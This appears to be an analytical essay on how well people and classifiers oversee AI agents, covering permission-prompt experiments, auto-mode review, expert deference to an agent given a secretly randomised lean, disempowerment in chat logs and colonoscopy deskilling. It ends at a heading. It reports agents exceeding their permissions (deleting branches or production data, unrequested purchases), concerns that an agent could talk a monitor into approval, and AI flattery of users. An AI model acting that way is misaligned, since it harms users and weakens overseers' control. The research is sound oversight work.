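Anthropic measured the detection rate by planting dangerous commands, much as airports test screeners by projecting fictional weapons into X-ray images. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

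The testers refused the command 143 times, a detection rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
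| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

At least one of the two checks caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a human like these testers to the classifier therefore raises the detection rate by about 0.6 percentage points, but requires every user to answer every prompt.

The human check also added less than expected from its overall detection rate. At that rate, testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses, but they caught 6. Commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too, so multiplying the miss rates of the two checks would somewhat overstate their combined safety.

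Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

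Fatigue also can't explain most of the failure. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so regular breaks would at best restore a detection rate of about 17%. Perhaps the testers couldn't tell what the commands did, or didn't think it mattered.

### How far the result applies to ordinary work

The testers had a good reason not to care, because they were working in somebody else's test environment, where a dangerous command couldn't destroy anything of theirs. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. A tester who approved a dangerous command because they thought nothing there could break was being fairly sensible, but the approval counted as a miss. People who guard their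 own production systems may well do better than 13.6%.

Other features of the experiment could have made it easier than real work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes are often subtler. In its March account, Anthropic describes agents that take more initiative than the user intended, for instance by deleting remote copies of code after a vague request to "clean up old branches", which can look like reasonable problem-solving. The test environment probably matters more than these features, so 13.6% is more likely to be too low than too high for careful professionals, but nobody has measured by how much.

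Because each tester got only one dangerous command, the experiment also couldn't show how detection varies between people. An average of 13.6% could mean that everyone catches roughly one dangerous command in seven, or that one person in seven reads every prompt and catches them all. In the first case the prompts need fixing, while in the second a company could find its careful reviewers and give them the important decisions.

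The published results don't include how often the testers or the classifier rejected harmless commands. The classifier probably didn't catch 89% of dangerous commands just by blocking nearly everything, because in Anthropic's earlier tests on 10,000 real actions by its employees, it blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones. Those tests also included 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. The classifier missed 17% of these, or about nine, which is too few for a precise estimate.

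Anthropic was also studying its own product, and had reason to want this result because auto mode lets agents run for longer without interruption. It hasn't published the commands, and both detection rates depend on which ones it chose. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that an early version of auto mode let through 81% of overreaching actions in tasks designed to leave the limits of the user's permission unclear, partly because its classifier didn't review edits to files inside the project. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer independent of Anthropic, accepts the main conclusion. He agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation that the classifier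 can withstand deliberate attacks.

An independent experiment produced a much higher human detection rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and about 6% of the necessary ones, so they approved about 73% of all actions.

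The two results are compatible. In Yan's study, 39% of the actions were bad, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad action among dozens, and research on baggage screening found that people miss more of what they rarely see. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, and the session took only about 11 minutes. Her participants had a different question to answer, which was whether an action went beyond the task. But even under these favourable conditions, they approved four in ten of the actions they should have stopped. Some kinds of overreach were hard to recognise. An unrequested phone call to the airport was approved by 88% of participants, while only 21% let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling.

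Questionnaires would have missed most of this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and 76.6% said they took more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Those answers are hard to reconcile with testers approving 86% of clearly dangerous commands, even allowing for the artificial setting. Yan found that participants felt highly in control under all three permission designs she tested, including the one that allowed the most overreach.

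### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic examined.

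This evidence comes from real work, but it has a serious selection problem. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so comparing them requires knowing what share of manual and auto sessions the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto sessions, for example, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto sessions, which reverses the result. The company didn't publish the flagging rates needed to rule this out.

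Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so people who followed the advice used manual mode where there was more to damage. Many users had also written broad allow-rules, so some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that never produced a prompt. The comparison gives some reassurance that auto mode wasn't causing many disasters, but it can't establish that auto mode was safer.

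### A failed check removed, or a withdrawal completed

Like Anthropic, the company behind Cursor, another coding tool, is replacing prompts with automatic review, which is now the default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the same reason as Anthropic, that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Cursor's classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and usually sends its explanation back to the agent, which then looks for a safer route. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats.

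These changes can be read as removing a check that had already failed. On the experiment's numbers, dropping the human from a system that has the classifier lowers detection by 0.6 points. The classifier doesn't tire, and Anthropic says it gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into approving something. Grigorev, by contrast, saw the agent's explanation and found it logical.

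Removing some prompts might improve human review of the rest. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which every request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, so beyond a certain point asking more often makes the system less safe. The model is based on assumptions about fatigue rather than observations of people, and Yan's experiment doesn't support it. In one of her groups, an automatic reviewer cut the prompts from 18 to 10 while still referring all seven overreaching actions to the participants. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than participants who had to answer every prompt. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this result doesn't refute the model, but it suggests that people who see fewer prompts won't automatically give each one more attention.

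Automatic approval can also be read as the last step in the human's withdrawal from oversight. Mitchell and colleagues argue that keeping a human in the loop works only if that person can independently see what the system is doing, and that people lose awareness of a system's state as they move from taking part to watching. A user who clicks through prompts at least glances at the agent's actions. Without prompts, the user may learn of an action only from its effects. Mitchell and colleagues would prefer that developers redesign the checks, with deliberate pauses at important moments and displays that help people understand the system's current state. They also warn that because developers train models on human feedback, poor oversight could shape the next generation of agents. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as a user's settled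 preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

If the classifier that replaces the prompts blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. After a long stretch without reviewing anything, the person then has to judge an agent that keeps proposing suspicious actions. This is very close to the position of Bainbridge's plant operators. Anthropic also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The advice is reasonable, but it depends on people recognising when the stakes are high, which Grigorev failed to do because he thought he was deleting duplicates.

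Both readings can be true. The classifier is very probably a better check on any single command than a tired user. Whether people have lost control depends on whether they still oversee the agent in some other way after they stop answering prompts.

### What experienced users do instead of approving

The best data on this come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study published in February that drew on records of real Claude Code use, when manual approval was still the default. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. Among those with around 750 sessions, more than 40% did. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

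Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong rather than by approving each step. On this view, effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also concludes that oversight changes form rather than disappearing, but it relies on the same study, so it isn't separate confirmation. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, while 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

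Part of the rise in interruptions comes from the change of mode, because users in manual mode can refuse an unwanted action, while users with automatic approval have to interrupt it. The same amount of intervention would therefore produce more interruptions. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. The comparison also doesn't follow the same people over time. It covers users who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions must have used Claude Code exceptionally often. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the increase as small, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

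The reasons for interrupting matter more than the number. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users also interrupted because they had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Preventing a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons listed, although some of the corrections may have done so. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers named a misunderstood task as a reason for intervening, and 34% named a risky or destructive command. People evidently check whether the agent is doing what they want, which is valuable, but an agent can do the requested task in a dangerous way.

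Interruption rates, like approval rates, don't show how many turns *needed* an interruption. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This may be a sign of justified trust, as Anthropic treats it, but complacency would produce the same fall in interventions. An evaluator could distinguish trust from complacency by planting an error in a session with automatic approval and recording whether the user stops the agent, finds the error afterwards or never notices it.

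Such a test would have to include errors that unfold at different speeds. In the February study, half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. Someone who looks in occasionally during a long run can catch an agent that has misunderstood the task. They have almost no chance of interrupting a single command that deletes a database, because the command may finish before they have read it. Irreversible actions need a check before they run, even if someone can interrupt the agent. Only about 0.8% of the agent actions in a separate sample from Anthropic's customers appeared to be irreversible.

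## Expert analysts and chat users: measuring how often people adopt the AI's view

A planted dangerous command works as a test because everyone can agree afterwards that the user should have refused it. But many expert decisions have more than one acceptable answer. A statistician choosing between two sound methods, for example, can use either without making a mistake. If she uses whichever one the AI suggests, she has handed over the decision. A detection rate can't measure this, because there is no bad output to catch.

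Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption about such work, which is that the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Checking that assumption requires a way to measure the agent's influence on questions that have no right answer.

### Older measures of reliance on advice

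Psychologists have long measured how far advice moves people. In a common type of experiment, a person makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. The *weight of advice* is the distance the person moved, as a fraction of the distance to the advice:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

Someone who first guesses 100, is advised 140 and settles on 130 has moved three quarters of the way to the advice, which is a weight of advice of 0.75. Ignoring the advice gives zero, and adopting it completely gives one. Researchers can calculate this without knowing the correct answer, but they need the person's first estimate, and people who work with an AI agent often have no opinion of their own when the agent offers one. Asking them for an opinion beforehand would change what they do, since people tend to defend a view they have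 already stated.

Researchers can also vary the advice and see whether people's judgements change with it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price influenced their valuations as much as it influenced those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the professionals largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own judgement. Because the researchers had set the prices, they could measure the influence without knowing what the houses were worth or relying on the estate agents' own accounts.

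Most research on reliance on machines has instead used tasks with known answers, where researchers can count both the bad advice people accept and the good advice they reject. Experts make both mistakes. The Transmitter also reports that when 50 professional mammography readers used computer-aided detection, the six most skilled became worse at finding difficult cancers. In an experiment described in The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), an AI tool outperformed two-thirds of radiologists, but access to its predictions didn't improve the radiologists' average performance, partly because they often overrode the tool's high-confidence predictions. Because experts don't defer to machines everywhere, a high rate of deference in one kind of work can't be assumed in another.

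### A coin flip behind each decision

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme for researchers, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) randomised the opinions of an AI agent. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service at a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or discontinue the service.

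The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes the task in detail in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up for the service. The board wanted to expand it if it raised farms' productivity by roughly 3% to 4%, but hadn't said how to measure productivity. Farms had also chosen for themselves whether to enrol, so the enrolled farms might have been better run to begin with. An analyst had to make four choices on the way to an estimate:

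| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield relative to operating costs |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time | A direct comparison of farms, with statistical adjustment for their other differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | The whole membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count for more |

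A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to push it past the board's threshold.

For each analyst, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each decision, and a fifth flip determined whether it would lean towards expanding the service or discontinuing it. The analysts knew nothing about this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, explains that the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned side honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

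On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, the figure would have been about 50%, because the coin flips were unrelated to the analysts' own preferences.

### From 86% agreement to a 72-point effect

Some of that 86% is coincidence, since an analyst who would have measured yield per hectare anyway agrees with an agent that happens to favour it. Randomisation makes it possible to remove the coincidences. Call the two options A and B. Let *a* be the share of analysts who choose A when the agent favours A, and *b* the share who choose A when the agent favours B. Then:

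**effect of the lean = a − b**

If each lean comes up half the time, the agreement rate is the average of *a* and 1 − *b*. The effect, *a* − *b*, is therefore twice the agreement rate minus one, which is 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72, or 72 percentage points. This equals the 86% who went with the lean minus the 14% who went against it.

To interpret the 72 points, suppose that nobody reacts against the agent by choosing an option *because* the agent opposed it. Every choice then either follows the lean or would have been the same whichever way the coin fell. In 100 choices, the numbers would be:

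| | Choices | Choices that match the agent's lean |
|---|---|---|
| Choice depends on the lean | 72 | 72 |
| Choice is the same under either lean | 28 | 14 |
| **Total** | **100** | **86** |

On this assumption, a coin flip decided 72% of the analytical choices. If some people did react against the agent, more than 72% of the choices must have followed it, because the subtraction cancels some of those choices against the contrary ones. The share can't have been higher than 86%, because only 86% of the choices matched the agent's lean.

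An agreement rate from ordinary work would not support any of these calculations. KIberblick describes a check in which the agent had no assigned lean and picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If an analyst agreed with such an agent 86% of the time, the analyst might be copying it, or might have learned from the same textbooks that shaped its preferences. Approval rates have the same weakness. In both cases, the evaluator can fix this by controlling what the agent presents, which means whether the command in a permission prompt is bad or which option the agent recommends in a judgement call.

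The check also shows that agents have consistent preferences even when nobody assigns them any, which matters more if many teams share one model.

### The final recommendation and changes of mind

Herdagdelen and colleagues had registered four estimates of the lean's effect:

| What the analysts did | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a given option on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
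| Chose a given final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoned a position they had already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |

The lean had a much weaker effect on the final recommendation. The p-value of 0.069 means that if the lean had no effect, chance would produce a result this extreme about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The 23-point result is even weaker evidence. These estimates are less precise because each analyst made only one recommendation, compared with four analytical decisions. The trial can't rule out either a moderate effect or none.

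The effect may have been smaller here because the analysts by this stage had an estimate of the service's benefit and a threshold to compare it with, both of which bore directly on the recommendation. They had no such evidence on whether yield per hectare was a better measure than yield relative to costs.

The estimate, however, came out of the four earlier choices. Herdagdelen and colleagues ran a further analysis, which they hadn't registered, using the four leans to predict whether an analyst would recommend expanding or discontinuing the service. The predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Some of the improvement could be luck, because there were so few recommendations to predict. But it fits the design of the task, in which the choice of method could push the estimate over the threshold. An agent that gave no advice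 on the final recommendation could still have determined much of it, and an evaluator who randomised only the agent's final advice would have missed this.

When the agent disagreed with a position an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched to the agent's side 60% of the time. The 53-point effect implies that analysts changed position about 7% of the time when the agent agreed with them. People sometimes change their minds for their own reasons, so without this comparison the whole 60% would seem to be the agent's effect.

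KIberblick reports that the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position on 77% of decisions, so the switching result probably rests on no more than about 46 of the 200 decisions. On 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent person might choose the other option. In most cases, then, the agent gave its view and its reasons to an analyst who probably had no view yet, rather than overcoming an opposing one.

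### What the analysts said afterwards

When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments that the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Most of them accurately recalled their decisions, so they hadn't forgotten what happened. According to KIberblick, nobody suspected that the agent's preferences had been set in advance, and the analysts who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

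According to 新智元, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind called this a classic case of subliminal manipulation, which seems too strong. The agent was secretly assigned a lean, but it made its arguments openly on the screen, and they were honest arguments for defensible options. Analysts who repeated them may have found them convincing. It also isn't odd to leave the agent out of a justification. Someone explaining why they weighted farms by production will naturally talk about production, and might also leave out a colleague who first suggested it.

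Herdagdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. The distinction matters for oversight because merely going along involves none of the judgement needed to weigh an argument and accept it. The lean's effect is the same size in both cases, so to tell them apart, an evaluator could ask analysts to make the best case for the option they rejected, or see whether they change their choice when someone else presents the opposing argument.

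The analysts' accounts are nonetheless a poor way to find out how much an AI influenced them, as Stephen Turner concludes from the trial in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026). Turner adds that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices its author barely considered. An organisation that asked these analysts to disclose how the AI had influenced their reasoning would have learned little, as it would have from the estate agents who denied that the listed price affected them.

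### How much weight the trial can bear

Fifty people is a small sample, but an effect of 72 points is far too large to be due to chance. The small sample matters more when asking who is susceptible. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the influence. But a trial this small could easily miss a real difference between, say, novices and veterans, so it doesn't show that experience offers no protection.

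The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Researchers normally register a plan before collecting data so that they can't choose the analysis that gives the most striking result. The main analysis simply compares two randomly assigned groups, and almost no choice of method could have produced a 72-point difference without a real effect. Late registration is a greater concern for the secondary results, which could be analysed in more ways.

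Other features of the trial limit how far its result applies elsewhere:

- The researchers picked decisions on which both options were defensible. People presumably resist more when one option is clearly worse, so the 72 points can't be read as the chance that an expert will accept bad advice.
- Hidden instructions told the agent to take a side. An agent without them might present its preferences less forcefully, or mention alternatives more often.
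- The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and no real cooperative depended on their answer. KIberblick notes that nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. A specialist in agricultural economics might have arrived with firm views about how to measure productivity.
- There was only one task, with synthetic data.

Anthropic was again studying its own product, but it had less to gain from this result than from the finding that its classifier outperformed people at reviewing commands.

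Some evidence also favours the agent. According to IT之家, 55% of the analyses people did without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. 新智元 reports that 61 analysts took part and 11 of them chose to work without AI, so the percentages correspond to about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50.

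A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 11 people on one side. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to work without AI, so the analysts who turned down the agent may have differed in skill, patience or how seriously they took the exercise. Any of these could account for some of the flaws. Finding out how many flaws the agent prevented would require a randomised comparison.

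Even if the agent prevented most of them, this wouldn't contradict the main finding. An analyst can produce correct code with a sound method and still have let the agent choose among the sound methods. As KIberblick points out, checking only for errors won't reveal this, because nothing in the analysis is wrong. How often people follow a capable agent on such choices is a separate question from whether it is reasonable to do so.

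Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Both ideas address what happened in the sessions, where the agent usually spoke first and argued for one side. Neither has been tested in the same way yet, but this would be simple to do by giving half the analysts the redesigned agent and measuring how far the 72 points fall.

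### Analysts on a task that can go wrong

A smaller study from the same month, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), reports different findings about expertise. Twenty professionals with varying knowledge of data science completed a data-science test that a major American company uses in hiring. They all used the same AI agent and spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted finishing less of the test so that they could break the task into parts and scrutinise the agent's output.

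Here solutions could be invalid, and an expert who knows what a broken analysis looks like has a reason to stop the agent and check. The same knowledge doesn't help much in choosing between two valid analyses, which may be why Herdagdelen and colleagues found no reliable protective effect of experience. If this is right, an organisation can't use its experts' record of catching errors as evidence that they are making the judgement calls themselves.

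The two studies also seem to disagree about whether agents lead to bad work because they compare different things. One found fewer serious flaws in the work of analysts who had an agent than in the work of those who didn't. The other found that heavier delegation went with more invalid solutions. Using an agent may be better than not using one, and people who use one may still do better by handing over less.

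Iqbal's result calls for some caution because the participants chose how much to delegate. Those who knew least probably had the most reason to delegate and the highest chance of an invalid answer however much they delegated. Speaking aloud may also have made people more deliberate than they would be when working alone. But the method records hesitation, doubts and decisions not to check, which a finished analysis leaves out. With only 20 people, the study is better for finding out how deference happens than for estimating how common it is.

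### Looking for deference in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments like these require people to spend an hour on an invented task, but developers also have records of what their users do every day. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude on Anthropic's chat service from one week in December 2025.

They looked for *situational disempowerment*. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Since a conversation seldom reveals someone's real values, the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for this to happen. They had three categories, each with four levels from none to severe:

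| Category | What it covers | Example of the severe level |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The AI could lead the user to false beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user delegates moral judgements to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion potential | The user delegates decisions or actions that involve their values | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

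The researchers used language models to read the conversations. A small model first removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model then rated the rest. It also rated four *amplifying factors* that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it in daily life, and personal vulnerability. Finally, the software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study the patterns without reading people's private messages.

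Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. The other two categories were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

Moderate and severe cases together made up roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and roughly 5% of those about health or society, but less than 1% of those about software development. In the relationship conversations, some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest and accepted complete messages, including emojis, and advice on how many hours to wait before replying. A few later wrote that they regretted sending the AI's words, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

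These rates are rough. Sharma and colleagues checked the larger model against human raters, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of the human rating. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, since a moderate case that the model rates as severe still counts as agreement. Small error rates also matter more when the event is rare. If the model wrongly gave a severe rating to one harmless conversation in 2,000, mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The screening step led to undercounting, because it discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. The researchers warn against treating the results as precise estimates.

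The categories also only partly match deference. In reality distortion, the AI most often flattered users by endorsing what they already believed. It adopted the user's view, which is close to the opposite of what happened to the analysts. The other two categories are nearer to deference. Users who asked the AI for moral verdicts rarely pushed back on them, and users who asked for scripts or instructions often accepted them passively. Sharma and colleagues say that deference isn't disempowering in itself. A patient who follows a doctor's advice may be acting in line with their own values.

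### Rising rates and favourable ratings

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others. They sampled more than 500,000 from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

The cause of this increase is unclear. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about can't be the whole explanation. But people choose whether to leave a rating, and the kind of person who leaves one may have changed. As models improved, fewer users would have left ratings to complain about plain failures such as broken code, so conversations about personal matters would make up a larger share of the rated ones even if their number stayed the same. Users may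 also have become more willing to discuss personal difficulties. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was too gradual for a release alone to explain it.

Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average in all three categories. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, often because they had expressed regret, but stayed above average when users seemed to have come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A developer who tracked only user satisfaction would therefore see many of these conversations as successes.

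Such ratings can also influence how developers train later models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to lead an AI to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the answers the preference model scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. This is better than would be expected from the user ratings, but it also means this part of training did little to correct the problem.

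### Consequential tasks and who directs them

In August, Anthropic (2026) published early results from outside researchers it had given access to aggregated usage data. One group, the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford University, studied how people divide work with Claude in about 250,000 conversations from April and May. In more than half of these conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. They did so most often when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

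People also stayed in charge of the work in almost three out of four conversations, with Claude supporting them, and they mostly reworked what it wrote before using it. But people can direct the work and still adopt the AI's view. The analysts in Herdagdelen's trial had the assignment, gave the agent its instructions and wrote up the recommendation in their own names, yet the agent's lean determined most of their analytical choices. Similarly, a chat user can rewrite every sentence of a legal letter and still pursue the claim the AI favored.

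The Stanford researchers worked independently, and Anthropic could review their findings only on limited grounds such as privacy and accuracy. But they depended on the company's tool, an updated version of the one Sharma and colleagues used. Researchers write a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researchers see only the totals and summaries. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will answer even when a conversation contains little relevant evidence. If asked to find a problem in each conversation, it will find one. Anthropic removed the results of one question from another group's study because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. The sample also left out business accounts, so it missed much of the work in which an employer relies on an expert's independent judgement.

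One study found severe warning signs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and the other found that people delegated something important in more than half. These findings are compatible because delegating something important doesn't necessarily distort a person's beliefs or values. But neither figure measures how often people adopt the AI's view.

### What a transcript leaves out

No classifier, however good, can determine from the text of a conversation alone what the user would have decided without that conversation. The coin flips made it possible to estimate this, at least on average. The pipeline that Sharma and colleagues built would probably have discarded the analysts' sessions at the first step as technical work. If it had kept them, the model would have processed professional conversations in which an agent gave honest advice and a qualified person accepted it.

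The transcripts also omit what users do outside the conversation. A user who writes "perfect" may then check the answer with a lawyer, and one who argues with the AI may do what it proposed anyway. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't follow anyone over time. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They regard both figures as lower bounds because people who regret following the AI's advice may not return to say so.

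Transcripts show whether the agent stated a preference before the user did, whether it described the alternatives, and whether the user asked about them. A developer could count these events in ordinary sessions without running an experiment. The counts would identify conversations in which deference was likely, but they wouldn't measure how often it happened.

Researchers can learn more by linking conversations to information about the user. Harari (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined 17,930 turns of conversation with an AI agent that guided people in thinking about their careers. The conversations came from research that included a randomised trial, in which other participants completed the same programme as a written questionnaire. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans, and more doubtful about them, than those who used the questionnaire.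 The conversations alone couldn't have shown this, because the comparison depended on surveys and on a group that never spoke to the agent.

Harari then looked in the transcripts for an explanation. The agent's instructions told it not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half its turns and almost never challenged them. The worse outcome was instead associated with how often the agent pressed people to decide. People made each decision once in the questionnaire, but the agent asked again when they hesitated, and those it pressed most ended up the most doubtful. The pressing may have caused the doubt, or people who were already doubtful may have hesitated more and so been pressed more. To find out which, a researcher would have to randomise how often the agent asks.

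## Colonoscopy with AI: testing whether skill declines when the tool is removed

You can't tell from a record of someone working with an AI how well they would do the work alone. The best-known attempt to measure this comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's large bowel and looks for polyps, which are growths on the lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can develop into cancer, so the doctor removes them. AI systems for colonoscopy mark possible polyps on the video during the examination.

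### What the adenoma detection rate measures

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Clinics record it routinely, and patients whose endoscopist has a high rate are less likely to die of colorectal cancer after a colonoscopy. Few other professions have such a good measure of skill. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, think the rate is linked to deaths probably because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the lining.

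Despite its name, it isn't a detection rate in the sense of the share of bad items that a reviewer catches, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctor missed. Let *p* be the share of patients who have an adenoma, and *h* the share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one. Then:

**adenoma detection rate = p·h**

The rate falls if doctors get worse at finding adenomas (a lower *h*), but also if fewer of their patients have any (a lower *p*). Patients' age makes a large difference. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger patients.

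### The fall at four Polish clinics

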